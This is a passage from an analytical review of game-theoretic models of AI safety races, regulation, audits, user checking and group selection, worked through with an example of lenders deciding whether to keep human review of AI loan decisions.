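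The lending example has the same three zones, with the AI's error rate in place of the disaster risk and a dilemma zone from 1.14% to 1.71%. The race's single prize fits lending less well, because a lender that answers slightly faster than its rival gains only slightly more business. In the race, a developer that is only 1% faster still takes the whole prize, B, so unsafe conduct wins unless the disaster risk exceeds about 67%. Another difference is that safety in the race is a way of building a product, whereas a lender reviews decisions month after month and can start or stop at any time. Later studies put the race on networks and tested a version of it in the laboratory, but they kept the single prize.

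In these models, "better" also refers only to the developers' average earnings. Han and colleagues examine disasters that hurt a rival developer, but not ones that hurt the public. Below a risk of 33%, unsafe development may be good for the companies in the race and bad for everyone else. The same is true of unreviewed lending at an error rate of 1%.

### A fine for not reviewing

Suppose a regulator wants lenders to review at that error rate, where Δ is −0.5. It fines non-reviewers an amount F, and each month it catches any one of them with probability q. The payoff advantage of reviewing becomes

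Δ = deL − c − g + qF,

so review persists if qF exceeds 0.5. A fine of 2 is enough if the regulator catches more than a quarter of non-reviewers each month, and a fine of 10 if it catches more than a twentieth. In a market of only two lenders, where a non-reviewer's speed counts double, qF has to exceed 0.9.

A rare large fine and a frequent small one with the same average cost have the same effect on lenders that compare average profits, but not on lenders that copy whoever did better last month. For example, two schemes might each cost a non-reviewer an average of 2 a month, one by fining it 2 every month and the other by fining it 20 in one month out of ten. Under the copying rule of Traulsen and colleagues, with β = 1, a reviewer that looks at a non-reviewer's latest month copies it 31% of the time under the first scheme and 69% of the time under the second. A non-reviewer that looks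 at a reviewer copies it 69% and 31% of the time, respectively. Review therefore spreads under the small monthly fine but dies out under the large occasional one, because a non-reviewer that is fined only occasionally earns more than a reviewer in nine months out of ten.

### When auditors can visit only so many lenders

So far q has not depended on how many lenders review. But a real regulator has limited staff. Suppose it can carry out 0.1 audits per lender each month (ten in a market of a hundred) and audits only non-reviewers. Each non-reviewer is then audited with probability q = 0.1/(1 − x), capped at 1. With F = 2, Δ depends on how many lenders review.

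| Share of reviewers | Chance that a non-reviewer faces an audit | Expected fine | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 40% | 17% | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 60% | 25% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 50% | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| 90% or more | 100% | 2.0 | +1.5 |

The threshold is at 60% reviewers. Above it, the few remaining non-reviewers can expect frequent visits from auditors, so more of them start to review and the rest face even more visits. Below it, there are too many non-reviewers for any one of them to worry about audits. With the same rules, fine and number of auditors, a market that starts at 65% reviewers reaches 90% in about five units of time, while one that starts at 55% falls to 10% in about thirteen.

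With k audits per lender and a fine of F, the threshold is 1 − 2kF, as long as F is above 0.5. A fine of 5, or 25 audits a month with the original fine, would remove the threshold and make review spread from any starting point. The regulator needs the extra audits only temporarily. If 10% of lenders review, it has to carry out at least 23 audits a month to make that share grow, but once the share passes 60%, ten are enough.

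When every organization reviews, auditors find nobody to fine and so look unnecessary. If the government then cuts audits to two a month, nothing visibly changes, but the share of organizations that must review for oversight to persist rises from 60% to 92%. If bad luck or staff departures later lower the share that do review to 90%, oversight collapses, whereas before the cut it would have recovered.

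All this assumes the regulator knows which lenders to audit. If it picks them at random, each faces an audit 10% of the time whatever the others do, Δ stays at −0.3, and review dies out. Customer complaints might help it choose. Response times might also help, since a lender that refuses people within seconds can't have had anyone read the file. But the lender could hide this by delaying its letters for a day. An auditor also has to distinguish a loan officer who reads refusals from one who clicks "approve" without looking.

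Fines can also keep review going after it has stopped being useful. At F = 2, full review remains stable even if the AI never makes a mistake, because dropping it would save a lender only 1.2. Even at an error rate of 1%, the fine makes lenders slightly poorer. Whether that loss is justified depends on the harm to applicants and the public.

### Rivals who punish and rivals who reward

Developers can also put pressure on one another. In their follow-up on rewards and punishments, Han and colleagues return to the short race and add safe developers who respond to what a rival did in the previous round. Some punish unsafe rivals by reporting misconduct or refusing to cooperate, which slows those rivals down. Others reward safe rivals by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds them up. Punishing and rewarding both take time and effort, so they slow the developer who does them.

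Punishment can work even when it is very inefficient. Suppose a punisher takes 1.125 off an unsafe rival's speed of 1.5 and the same amount off its own speed of 1. The punisher stops, and the rival continues at a quarter of its former speed. The punisher gives up almost nothing, since it was going to lose the race anyway, but the rival now needs about 264 rounds to win the prize instead of 67. This reduces the rival's earnings per round so much that the upper end of the dilemma zone drops from a disaster risk of 78% to about 56%. If punishment stops both developers, the zone disappears.

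Punishment that is cheap and effective has the opposite fault. A punisher that sacrifices 0.3 of its own speed to take 1 from an unsafe rival moves at 0.7 against the rival's 0.5, so it overtakes the rival and wins. Punishers can then spread even where the disaster risk is low and developers would earn more if all of them were unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. (For someone worried about harm to the public, it may be a welcome result.)

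Rewards never cause over-regulation in the cases studied, but rewarders help other safe developers, including those that give no rewards. These free riders do better than the rewarders and replace them, and unsafe developers then replace the free riders. Rewarders remain rare, yet they can make safety more common by being the first to displace unsafe developers. They do this best when rewards are large and add much more speed to the recipient than the rewarder gives up. If a rewarder gives up 1.5 of its own speed to add 3 to its partner's, selection favours it over unsafe developers at any disaster risk above 44%.

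In the dilemma zone, punishment reduces unsafe conduct at least as well as rewards do, unless the rewards are large and efficient. When both are available, punishers drive out rewarders, because punishers accept rewards without giving any. Han and colleagues recommend rewards while a technology's risk is unknown, and sanctions once the risk is clearly high. Their figures come from one set of parameter values (s = 1.5, W = 100, B = 10,000, 100 developers), though they checked that stronger selection doesn't change the pattern.

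### Agreements that firms may refuse

Over-regulation happens because punishers penalize every unsafe developer, whatever the risk. In their paper on voluntary commitments, Han and colleagues let developers decide beforehand whether to promise to be safe. An agreement takes effect only if both developers join. Their partner or an institution then punishes any who break their promise. Developers who refuse to join may do as they like.

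The agreement works because its members act safely only with each other. Two members earn 1 each, on the same scale as before. If a member meets a refuser, both are unsafe and each expects s(1 − p), the same as when two refusers meet. Leaving aside cheats and the cost of making an agreement, joining pays if 1 exceeds s(1 − p), which is also when developers as a group are better off safe. A refuser expects 0.6 when the disaster risk is 60%, so the agreement spreads, but 1.2 when the risk is 20%, so nobody wants to join.

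In the simulations, honest refusers dominate when the risk is low, and members who punish cheats dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At higher risks, most developers act safely without any agreement. Compared with punishment alone, agreements avoid over-regulation at low risk and reduce unsafe conduct at a risk of 60% for most combinations of how much punishment slows the punished and the punisher. The pattern holds for selection intensities of 0.1, 1 and 10, and when an institution does the punishing, whether it takes 0.5 or 1 off a cheat's speed. Some cheats survive if members have to punish one another and lose as much speed by doing so as the cheat does.

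Lenders with an error rate of 1.5% would have reason to sign such an agreement, but lenders with a rate of 1% would refuse. If the shared harm from public distrust is included, with h = 5, lenders at 1% would also sign, to avoid earning B − 6. Agreements can therefore protect lenders from harm they do to one another, but they cannot protect applicants from harm that costs the lenders nothing.

A lender would also find it hard to carry out the threat that holds the agreement together, which is to skip review when competing with firms that refuse to join. A developer in the race can match its rival's conduct because it faces one rival at a time, but a lender competes with many others, members and refusers alike, for the same applicants. It can't skip review only when competing with refusers, except perhaps where they and the members lend in separate towns.

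### Paying auditors who find nothing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) explain in *Both Eyes Open* why paying auditors for each offender they catch fails as an incentive to look carefully. They study a proposal called a regulatory market, in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator to show that they meet those targets.

A private regulator in the model can be diligent or lax. Being diligent lowers its payoff by 1 and lets it detect an unsafe company 60% of the time. A lax regulator avoids this loss but detects no unsafe companies. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only under a diligent regulator. The rest of the model is the AI race with a disaster risk of 60%, which is inside the dilemma zone.

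Under a bounty, the government pays regulators only for the unsafe companies they catch. But companies that respond to diligence behave safely once a regulator is diligent, so the regulator catches nobody and loses the 1 unit it spent on diligence. Regulators therefore do better by being lax, and companies stay unsafe almost all the time.

Under the paper's "vigilant incentive", the government pays every regulator and takes the money back from any found to have missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, a diligent regulator of responsive companies earns 0.2 and a lax one earns nothing. If lax regulators detect nothing, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of diligence. Diligent regulators and responsive companies then become the most common combination.

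The simulated bounty is also 1.2, which is too small to cover the cost of diligence. Even if every company were unsafe, a regulator that catches 60% of them would expect to earn only 0.72. The bounty would have to exceed 1.67 to cover the cost, so the comparison seems a little unfair. But no bounty pays a regulator whose companies are safe whenever it is looking.

Vigilant incentives can also fail to sustain oversight. If companies become safe regardless of who regulates them, a lax regulator keeps the full 1.2 and a diligent one is left with 0.2, so regulators grow complacent and unsafe companies can return. If every company is unsafe, a diligent regulator keeps its payment only 36% of the time and loses 0.57 on average, so few become diligent. A much larger payment would overcome that, but it would also produce diligent regulators in low-risk markets, where the model counts them as over-regulation.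 Bova and colleagues find that companies' behavior comes closest to what is best for them as a group when the detection rate is about 60%. Their scheme also requires a government that can discover afterwards what a regulator missed, because otherwise lax regulators keep their money.

The lending auditors face the same problem if their income is a share of the fines. That income disappears as review approaches 100%, so some auditors leave and the threshold rises. A flat budget with a penalty for missing offenders would keep the auditors from leaving.

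### Customers who stop checking

Customers could do some of the auditors' work. A lender would be less likely to drop human review if applicants would find out and go elsewhere. *Trust or Check?* models this kind of pressure between the users and developers of AI systems. It treats trust as checking less often, so an observer can measure trust separately from the decision to use a system.

Each user deals with the same developer for ten rounds and follows one of five strategies.

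- Some always use the AI and never check it.
- Some never use it.
- Some play tit for tat. They use it at first, check it every round, and stop when it was unsafe the last time.
- Some begin with tit for tat but learn to trust. After three safe rounds in a row they check only a quarter of the time, and they go back to tit for tat if a check reveals unsafe conduct.
- Some begin with tit for tat but learn to distrust. After three unsafe rounds they stop using the AI and check only a quarter of the time whether it has improved.

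Safe developers incur a cost of 0.5 per round, while unsafe developers face a penalty that ranges from 0.1 to 1 across the examples. A developer gains 4 whenever a user adopts its system. A user gains 4 from a safe system, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and incurs a cost for every check.

With a penalty of 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, and a safe one earns 3.5. But users who check leave an unsafe developer after the first round, so it earns an average of only 0.39 per round from each of them over the ten rounds. If every user adopts at first, developers earn more by being safe once about 11% of users check.

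Those 11% do worse than everyone else. Once developers are safe, a user who never checks benefits from other users' monitoring and gains 4. A tit-for-tat user gains 4 minus the full cost of monitoring, and a user who has learned to trust gains 4 minus nearly half that cost. Imitation therefore reduces the number of users who check until developers can profit from being unsafe again.

The replicator equation for this game has three simple outcomes that can be stable.

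| Outcome | Stable if |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI, and developers are unsafe | Unsafe AI harms its users |
| Everyone uses AI, and developers are unsafe | Unsafe AI still benefits its users, and the penalty is below the cost of safety |
| Everyone uses AI, and developers are safe | The penalty is above the cost of safety |

*Trust or Check?* concludes that safe systems become widespread if penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and the cost of checking is low enough for users to check at least occasionally. But the cost of checking doesn't appear in any of the three conditions. It affects which outcome the population reaches and how long safe conduct lasts when penalties are too weak to sustain it.

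The table also shows why a high penalty may not be enough. If unsafe AI harms its users, the first outcome is stable at any penalty, because a developer with no users gains nothing by paying for safety and users have no reason to adopt an unsafe system. The first and third outcomes can therefore both be stable, and which one occurs depends on the starting point. If a government introduces heavy fines after a scandal has driven all users away, the fines might not bring back either users or safety.

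### Three ways for users to learn

In one of its three analyses, *Trust or Check?* models 100 users and 100 developers who copy one another and very rarely experiment. Users who check selectively dominate if a check costs less than about 0.2, a twentieth of what a safe system is worth to them. At higher costs, users adopt AI without checking if the penalty for unsafe conduct is high, and mostly avoid AI if it is low. At every monitoring cost, more users adopt AI when the two selective strategies are available than when tit for tat is the only way to check.

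Under the replicator equation, the outcome depends on the monitoring cost. When it is low, developers quickly become safe and users who learn to distrust become the most common type. At a cost of 0.5, the population cycles. Users become careless when developers are safe, their carelessness tempts developers to be unsafe, and users then become vigilant again. At a cost of 1, carelessness spreads so far that users abandon AI altogether once developers turn unsafe.

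The third method replaces imitation with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each user and developer estimates each strategy's payoff from its own experience, usually picks the best, and picks at random 1% of the time. Safe conduct is more robust under this method. Most developers remain safe at a monitoring cost of 1 because some users keep checking occasionally. Safe conduct declines at a cost of 1.5 and has disappeared by 2.

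Much of the difference comes from how often users and developers choose strategies at random. If they do so 10% of the time, 56% of developers are still safe at a monitoring cost of 2. Three of the five user strategies involve checking, so random choice alone makes about 6% of users check, more than half of the 11% needed. If users and developers learn faster and choose at random only 0.1% of the time, safety collapses at a monitoring cost of 1.

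Low-cost checks help under all three methods, but the methods differ several-fold in how low the cost must be, so none of these costs should be read as a target for policy. The replicator and Q-learning simulations also use a penalty of 0.1, well below the 0.5 cost of safety. They therefore test whether users can keep developers safe nearly on their own, rather than the combination of strong penalties and low-cost checks that the paper recommends. Tit-for-tat users and safe developers are never a stable combination when checks have any cost, so the safe outcome that the replicator equation produces with low-cost checks may be only temporary, even if it lasts a long time.

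As human review spreads, a fixed number of auditors puts more pressure on each remaining non-reviewer, which makes a high share of reviewers stable. But customers check less as bad lenders become rare, so their pressure fades. In a market that relied on customers alone, they would probably alternate between checking carefully and neglecting to check. If the market also had auditors, customers' complaints might raise the share of reviewers above the threshold, and auditors might then keep it there.

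### Letting reporters do the checking

Few loan applicants could find out whether a loan officer read their file, but a newspaper might. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators to a model with users, developers and regulators. A commentator can either pay to investigate, which always leads to the right recommendation, or guess and risk being wrong. Users either follow the recommendation or never adopt AI.

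If commentators always report the facts about developers, users learn to follow the commentators, and developers become safe even though regulators do nothing. Fines are unnecessary because unsafe developers have no customers. Reporting on regulators instead also leads to safe AI over a wide range of conditions, but it fails if regulation is very expensive and unsafe AI still has some benefit for users.

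In a second version, commentators act in their own interest. They keep investigating only if the cost is less than the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the sum of the reputation they gain by being right and the reputation they lose by being wrong. If half of guesses are wrong and the gain and loss are each 1, an investigation must cost less than 1. Factual reporting collapses when commentators gain little reputation by being right and lose little by being wrong.

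Balabanova and colleagues assume that a commentator who guesses is wrong equally often whatever developers do. This assumption probably makes honest reporting look easier to sustain than it is. In a market where every lender uses human review, a commentator who never investigated could call all of them safe and be right every time, and nobody would notice the lack of investigation until a lender stopped its reviews.

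## Does oversight survive better when organizations compete in groups or networks?

The lending examples have mostly assumed that lenders meet at random. That assumption disadvantages any practice whose benefits other organizations share, because shared benefits cancel out of Δ. In *Assortment of encounters and evolution of cooperativeness*, Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza (1982) noted that game theory had tacitly assumed random meetings, although these seem to be rare in nature. Family, social structure, customs and habits all make some encounters more likely than others.

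### When like meets like

Suppose paired lenders compete for applicants and also rely on each other's credit records. If a lender wrongly refuses an applicant and nobody catches the mistake, the refusal goes on the applicant's record and misleads the other lender. Let H be how much more harm a non-reviewer does to its partner per period than a reviewer does. Let a be the *assortment*, the probability that a lender is paired with its own kind instead of being paired at random.

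A reviewer then meets a non-reviewer with probability (1 − a)(1 − x), and loses g + H when it does. A non-reviewer gains g when it meets a reviewer, which happens with probability (1 − a)x, and loses H the rest of the time. The average payoffs are

π_R = B − c − (1 − d)eL − (1 − a)(1 − x)(g + H)

π_N = B − eL + (1 − a)xg − [1 − (1 − a)x]H

and their difference is

Δ = deL − c − (1 − a)g + aH.

Without assortment, H has no effect on Δ, however large it is. With assortment, reviewers lose less business to faster rivals, and non-reviewers suffer more from one another's mistakes. At an error rate of 1% with H = 2, Δ is −0.5 + 2.4a, so review persists when a exceeds about 0.21.

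The condition can also be written a(g + H) > c + g − deL. The right side is what a lender gives up by reviewing, here 0.5, and the left side is a times its partner's gain, here 2.4. This is Hamilton's rule from biology, with a in place of an animal's relatedness to those it helps. *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow* derives a more general condition for a rare social trait to invade a population divided into groups, and that condition reduces to Hamilton's rule when payoffs are linear.

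Setting H at 2 favors review. Since review catches 70% of errors, an uncaught error would have to cost the partner about 286 for H to be that high, nearly three times what it costs the lender that made it. If it costs each of them 100, H is 0.7 and the threshold for a rises to 0.45. Better AI also lowers H because there are fewer errors to pass on. With the partner's loss fixed at 286 per error, a has to exceed 0.61 at an error rate of 0.5%, and below about 0.3% review can't survive even with complete assortment.

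*The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* defines an index of assortativity that can be used to measure a. The index is the chance that a reviewer's partner reviews, minus the chance that a non-reviewer's partner does. If those chances are 60% and 39%, a is 0.21. Because Δ is the same at every x, a few reviewers who deal mainly with one another can start to spread at that value of a. A lone reviewer has no other reviewer to meet, so the first few have to start together.

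### Where assortment comes from

A supply chain can create assortment if firms that review buy only from others that do. This assortment changes who suffers from an error but not who competes for customers. In the lending model, applying assortment only to the harm raises the threshold slightly, from 0.21 to 0.25. The assortment fails when buyers can't verify what a supplier does, or when every supplier serves both kinds of firm.

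A country that requires review can keep faster rivals out of its market. But if errors still arrive from abroad at random, Δ is −0.1 at a 1% error rate even with complete protection from those rivals, because review costs 0.8 and saves only 0.7. If the country lets foreign firms serve its customers online, it loses the protection from rivals too.

Professional bodies can bring reviewers together if they inspect their members and expel those who stop reviewing. In their survey of social physics and AI, Han and colleagues mention consortia of AI laboratories that share safety benchmarks, and joint red-teaming, in which laboratories work together to find weaknesses in AI systems. These might help careful laboratories recognize one another, but members could still lose customers to laboratories that don't join.

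Any lender, whether or not it reviews, gains 2.4 by exchanging a partner that doesn't review for one that does. Non-reviewers therefore have an incentive to join a group of reviewers, and assortment lasts only if the group can recognize them and keep them out. Maine lobster fishers, one of Harré's case studies, protect their territories first with verbal warnings, then by interfering with an intruder's traps, and eventually by destroying gear. A lending association would need a lawful way to exclude non-reviewers.

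Assortment can also be negative, which is worse for review than random matching. In a market of N lenders, a is −1/(N − 1), because a lender can't meet itself. In a duopoly a is therefore −1, which is why business stealing counted double there. Military alliances may have a similar problem. Allies can insist on human checks among themselves, but the states they most need to keep up with are outside the alliance.

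### Races on networks

Organizations can have particular rivals without belonging to separate groups. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the AI race on networks, where each developer races against its neighbours and copies only them. Each developer is either always safe or always unsafe.

On a square grid, where every developer has four neighbours, the results are almost the same as when every developer races every other. But scale-free networks, in which most developers have a few links and a small number of hubs have very many, considerably reduce unsafe conduct in the race's dilemma zone. The effect is stronger when a developer's neighbours are also linked to one another.

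This is probably because a hub's neighbours copy its conduct, which then affects the hub's own earnings. At a disaster risk of 60%, a safe hub with fifty safe neighbours earns about 50 per round, in units where two safe developers earn 1 each. If the hub turns unsafe, it earns 60 at first but only 30 once its neighbours have copied it. Other developers then have less reason to copy it than to copy a hub that stayed safe.

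The network result depends on adding up a developer's earnings over all its races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide earnings by the number of links, most of the improvement disappears. For example, a small lender might copy a national bank's practices, including review, because the bank makes billions. If the lender compares profit per loan instead, the bank's size gives review no advantage. Growth in market share also depends on profit relative to size, so the network result applies more to imitation than to growth.

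Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers permanently safe, regardless of what they earned, starting with the best connected. In the dilemma zone of a short race, converting these hubs sharply reduced unsafe conduct among the other developers, and converting less connected developers afterward had a smaller effect. In a very long race, converting only the best connected of 1,000 developers was usually enough to make everyone safe. This happened even at low risk, where the paper treats universal safety as lost innovation. In a population without network structure, converting 10% of developers had very little effect on the rest.

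### Groups that learn from their best members

The most direct evidence that groups can protect human work from AI comes from the skill-learning model of Zhong and colleagues. In each generation, people try to copy the most skilled person they can find. The typical learner falls short by α, but results vary with a spread of β, and a few people surpass the person they copied. The next generation copies those few, so progress depends on the best learners rather than the average one.

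People can use no AI, use it as a complement (for suggestions), or use it as a substitute (to produce most of the output). In the main example, complement use cuts the error α by 20% and the spread β by 5%, while substitute use halves both. With the paper's baseline of α = 1 and β = 0.5, its formulas give the following results for 1,000 learners.

| Use of AI | Average learner, relative to the person copied | Best of 1,000 learners, relative to the person copied |
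|---|---|---|
| None | −0.71 | +2.7 |
| Complement | −0.53 | +2.8 |
| Substitute | −0.36 | +1.4 |

Substitute users are the most skilled on average in any one generation, so others imitate them, but a population of substitute users improves only about half as fast. In a single population, everyone learns from the same best person, so the benefit of having exceptional learners cancels out of the comparison between strategies, as shared harm does among lenders. Under the replicator equation, both uses of AI beat using none, but complement users can't resist invasion by substitute users. In separate simulations that each started with 10% early adopters of one AI strategy, the population with substitute users led at first, but the one with complement users overtook it after 18 generations.

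To test selection between groups, Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three groups. One began without AI, one with 10% complement users and one with 10% substitute users. People learned skills only within their own group but could copy an outsider's use of AI. Nobody moved between groups, so the model has no migration rate. Instead, it varies the probability that a person chooses whom to imitate from only their own group rather than from the whole population.

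In a single run with the probability set to 0.85, complement use became dominant. The settings printed for that run give both kinds of user the same reduction in error, which is probably a misprint. In a larger test with 100 runs, complement use spread only when the probability was above about 0.9. With three equal groups, this means that fewer than about one encounter in fifteen was with an outsider. When boundaries were weaker, complement use sometimes rose for a while before substitute users took over.

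The result also held with ten groups, but the paper doesn't test the effect of group size separately. Its formula implies that larger groups favour complement use, because a wide spread of results is more valuable when there are more learners, although the supplement draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Dividing a population into smaller groups doesn't always help either. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, splitting 120 individuals into groups increased cooperation when the benefit of cooperating was low, reduced it when the benefit was intermediate and made no difference when the benefit was high.

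Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving boundaries between organizations and training a variety of specialized AI models. But in their model, nobody stops an AI's mistakes or takes customers from a rival. The result would apply to lenders only if those that review learned from the best reviewers in their group and kept improving enough to offset the cost and delay. The modelled groups also started with different habits because the modellers gave them different early adopters, whereas real lenders may all buy the same AI system with the same default settings. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the learning model lacks strong empirical validation.

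### Falling in every group, rising overall

Selection between groups can raise the overall share of reviewers even while that share falls within every group. Imagine two regions with a hundred lenders each, where lenders deal at random with others in their own region. Reviewers make up 90% of lenders in the north and 10% in the south. With an error rate of 1% and H = 2, reviewers earn 0.5 less than non-reviewers in both regions. But the average northern lender earns 1.52 more than the average southern one, so northern lenders grow faster.

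The Price equation, named after the George Price who helped to introduce the ESS, separates the two effects. The rate at which the overall share of reviewers changes is

(covariance between groups of average payoff and share of reviewers) + (average covariance within groups of payoff and reviewing).

Here the first term is +0.304 and the second is −0.045, so the share starts to rise at 0.26 per unit of time. The assortment calculation also shows a rise. A reviewer's partner reviews 82% of the time and a non-reviewer's partner does so 18% of the time. The difference, *a*, is 0.64, well above the threshold of 0.21.

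The rise doesn't last. The overall share starts at 50%, peaks at about 74% after a little under two units of time, then falls to 42% after five units and 6% after ten. By then the north has almost entirely replaced the south, so it has no worse-off region left to outgrow, and non-reviewers are still gaining within it. Assortment disappears unless something renews it, such as new groups of reviewers.

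### Harré's two levels of selection

Harré proposes a version of the Price equation for organizations that include both people and AI systems. It has one term for selection between groups and separate terms for selection among people and among AI systems within them. Two more terms link people's success to the performance of the AI systems they work with, and the AI systems' success to the performance of those people. Success for an AI system might mean that the firm uses it more often or gives it more computing power.

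The two linking terms are useful descriptions, but Harré adds them without deriving them. The ordinary Price equation would not produce them, because it multiplies each individual's success by its own trait. "Success" is also hard to measure. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* notes that even biologists disagree about how to define a group's trait and fitness, and a department's budget may be a poor guide to whether its way of working will spread.

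Harré derives one result, for a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are years in jail. A player who defects receives an extra penalty for each previous defection. Once the total penalty exceeds one year, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. With a penalty of 0.4 years per defection, this happens after three defections. For a lender, the equivalent would be a fine that grows each time an inspector finds decisions that nobody reviewed.

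The replicator equation for firms' internal rules is less developed. Harré states it for firms that mix freely, without groups or networks, but doesn't solve it or give values for the payoffs and rule costs that would show which rules win. The case studies (algorithmic trading, Amazon's automated scheduling, the body that coordinates internet domain names, and the lobster fishery) illustrate the ideas but don't measure the terms of either equation. Amazon, for example, abandoned a scheduling system after workers protested, which shows one firm changing its practice rather than some firms displacing others. Harré lists how to measure the linking terms as an open question.

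### How fast groups must replace one another

Cooney (2018), in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, lets groups compete indefinitely. Individuals compete within each group, while groups with a higher average payoff copy themselves more often, and each copy replaces a randomly chosen group. For several families of payoffs, Cooney finds that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma survives only if λ, the strength of selection between groups relative to selection within them, exceeds a threshold.

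A short calculation gives the threshold for the lenders. In a group where nearly everyone reviews, the small share of non-reviewers grows at a rate of 0.5. The fraction of groups that remain close to full review therefore shrinks at a rate of 0.5θ, where θ measures how rare such groups were at the start. Groups of reviewers earn B − 1.1 per lender and groups of non-reviewers B − 3, so the former multiply relative to the latter at a rate of 1.9λ. Review survives if

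1.9λ > 0.5θ, or λ > 0.26θ.

If every share of reviewers is equally common among groups at the start, θ is 1, and one group in ten has at least 90% reviewers. To meet the threshold, groups of reviewers must be able to grow from 10% to 90% of all groups in the time non-reviewers take to grow from 10% to 90% of a group. At θ = 3, only one group in a thousand starts with at least 90% reviewers, and λ must be three times as large.

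Groups where every lender reviews avoid this decline until a member tries going without review or a non-reviewer moves in. An industry that starts with full review might therefore keep it for some time even if selection between groups is weak.

Selection between groups can preserve review only if groups of reviewers do better than groups of non-reviewers. Without the harm H, lenders at an error rate of 1% earn slightly more when none of them review, so selection between groups would remove review faster. Even a clear benefit to the group may not be enough to preserve it. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* (De Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier, 2013) studied bacteria that help their colony spread at a disadvantage to themselves. Bacteria that always helped were favoured only when those living together were closely related. Bacteria that regulated how much they helped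 got the benefits of spreading without the large disadvantage, which suggests that selective review may survive where full review can't. Cooney finds that when groups do best with a mix of strategies, they end up with fewer cooperators than would be best, however strong selection between groups becomes.

Selection between groups also has to keep pace with AI. Harré observes that AI systems can adapt within milliseconds and people within days or weeks, while institutional rules take months or years to change. A firm can switch off review in an afternoon, and a software supplier can offer that option to firms in every country at once. Choosing the wrong rules seldom makes a country or profession disappear. It can more quickly copy a more successful neighbour, but only if it can tell that review caused the success.

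Governments and large customers could create some of the missing selection between groups. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* argues that rewarding groups instead of individuals gives members a shared fate and so encourages them to cooperate. An insurer could do this by charging a whole network of lenders one premium based on the network's record. Careful and careless lenders in a network would face the same premium, so it would help review only if careful networks grew and displaced careless ones, or if the premium led members to expel lenders that stopped checking.

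Group selection can also make weak penalties more useful. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (2024) cites experiments and simulations in which group selection and reciprocity together sustained cooperation that neither could sustain alone. In the lending model, an expected fine of 0.4 a month is too small to sustain review by itself at an error rate of 1%, because Δ would still be −0.1. But when θ is 1, the fine would reduce the strength of group selection needed to sustain review from 0.26 to about 0.04.

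## What happens when less oversight changes human skill and public scrutiny?

A loan officer's ability to spot a bad refusal depends on how much she has practiced, and a lender's fear of scandal depends on what newspapers and regulators have noticed lately. In most of the models so far, the payoff advantage of reviewing, Δ, depends at most on how many lenders review now. If skill and public attention matter, Δ also depends on how many reviewed in the past.

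### Behaviour that changes its own payoffs

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, added this kind of history to the replicator equation. Their starting example is a pasture that many people graze. They follow the share of users who hold back, x, and the condition of the pasture, n, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (healthy):

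dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ(x, n)

dn/dt = εn(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)]

Here Δ is the payoff advantage of restraint, θ is how strongly restrained users restore the pasture relative to how strongly the others damage it, and ε is how fast the pasture responds. Overgrazing has the higher payoff on a healthy pasture, so it spreads until the pasture declines. Once the pasture is depleted, restraint has the higher payoff, so it spreads and the pasture recovers.

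Whether these swings last depends on how the gains from leading a change compare with the gains from following one. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, distinguish leading a "gold rush" (being the first to exploit a healthy resource) from following one. People can likewise lead or follow a movement to protect a depleted resource. In Weitz and colleagues' model, the swings grow if the product of the two gains from following exceeds the product of the two gains from leading. The population then spends longer and longer near each extreme before jumping to the next. If the gains from leading have the larger product, the swings die out. In the symmetric case that Weitz and colleagues solve first, the products are equal and the swings repeat forever at the same size. The speed ε affects the timing of the swings but not whether they grow, die out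 or repeat.

How fast the environment responds does matter if it also regrows or decays by itself. Tilman and colleagues find that when leading is beneficial in both states, lasting cycles require strong gains from following and an environment that responds slowly. Skill and public attention plausibly work this way, since both fade when nothing renews them.

### Skill that fades without practice

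At an error rate of 2%, let reviewers' skill s run from 0 to 1, and let them catch a fraction 0.7s of errors. Loan officers train and change jobs within one industry, so their skill gradually follows the share of lenders that review:

ds/dt = ε(x − s).

Review now prevents an expected loss of 1.4s, while checking and stolen business still cost 1.2, so

Δ = 1.4s − 1.2.

When every lender reviews, skill is 1 and Δ is +0.2, so full review is stable. When none review, skill is 0 and Δ is −1.2, so no review is also stable. Between these two states, Δ is zero when s is 0.86, and skill is constant only if x equals s, so the tipping point is at x = s = 0.86.

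This point is a saddle, which attracts the market from some directions and repels it in others. Write u and v for small departures of x and s from 0.86. Then

du/dt = 0.17v and dv/dt = ε(u − v),

where 0.17 is 1.4x(1 − x). Departures that grow or shrink at a constant rate λ must satisfy λ² + ελ − 0.17ε = 0. The two solutions multiply to −0.17ε, so one is positive and the other negative, however fast skill changes. A line through the saddle separates markets that regain full review from markets that lose it, and a market's side of the line depends on skill as well as on the share of reviewers.

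This is how a temporary cut can become permanent. Suppose ε is 0.1 and all lenders review until 40% of them suspend review during a hiring freeze. When the freeze ends, most of them resume, and the share of lenders that review returns to 90%. If the freeze lasted 3 units of time, skill has fallen to 0.90, reviewing is still worthwhile, and the market returns to full review. If it lasted 10 units, skill has fallen to 0.75 and Δ is −0.15. Lenders then abandon review faster than the remaining reviewers can rebuild their skill, which rises to about 0.80 and then declines. Twenty units after the freeze ends, fewer than half of lenders review. The market can return to full review only if the freeze lasts no more than about 7 units. Without skill decay, Δ would stay at +0.2 and review would recover from a freeze of any length.

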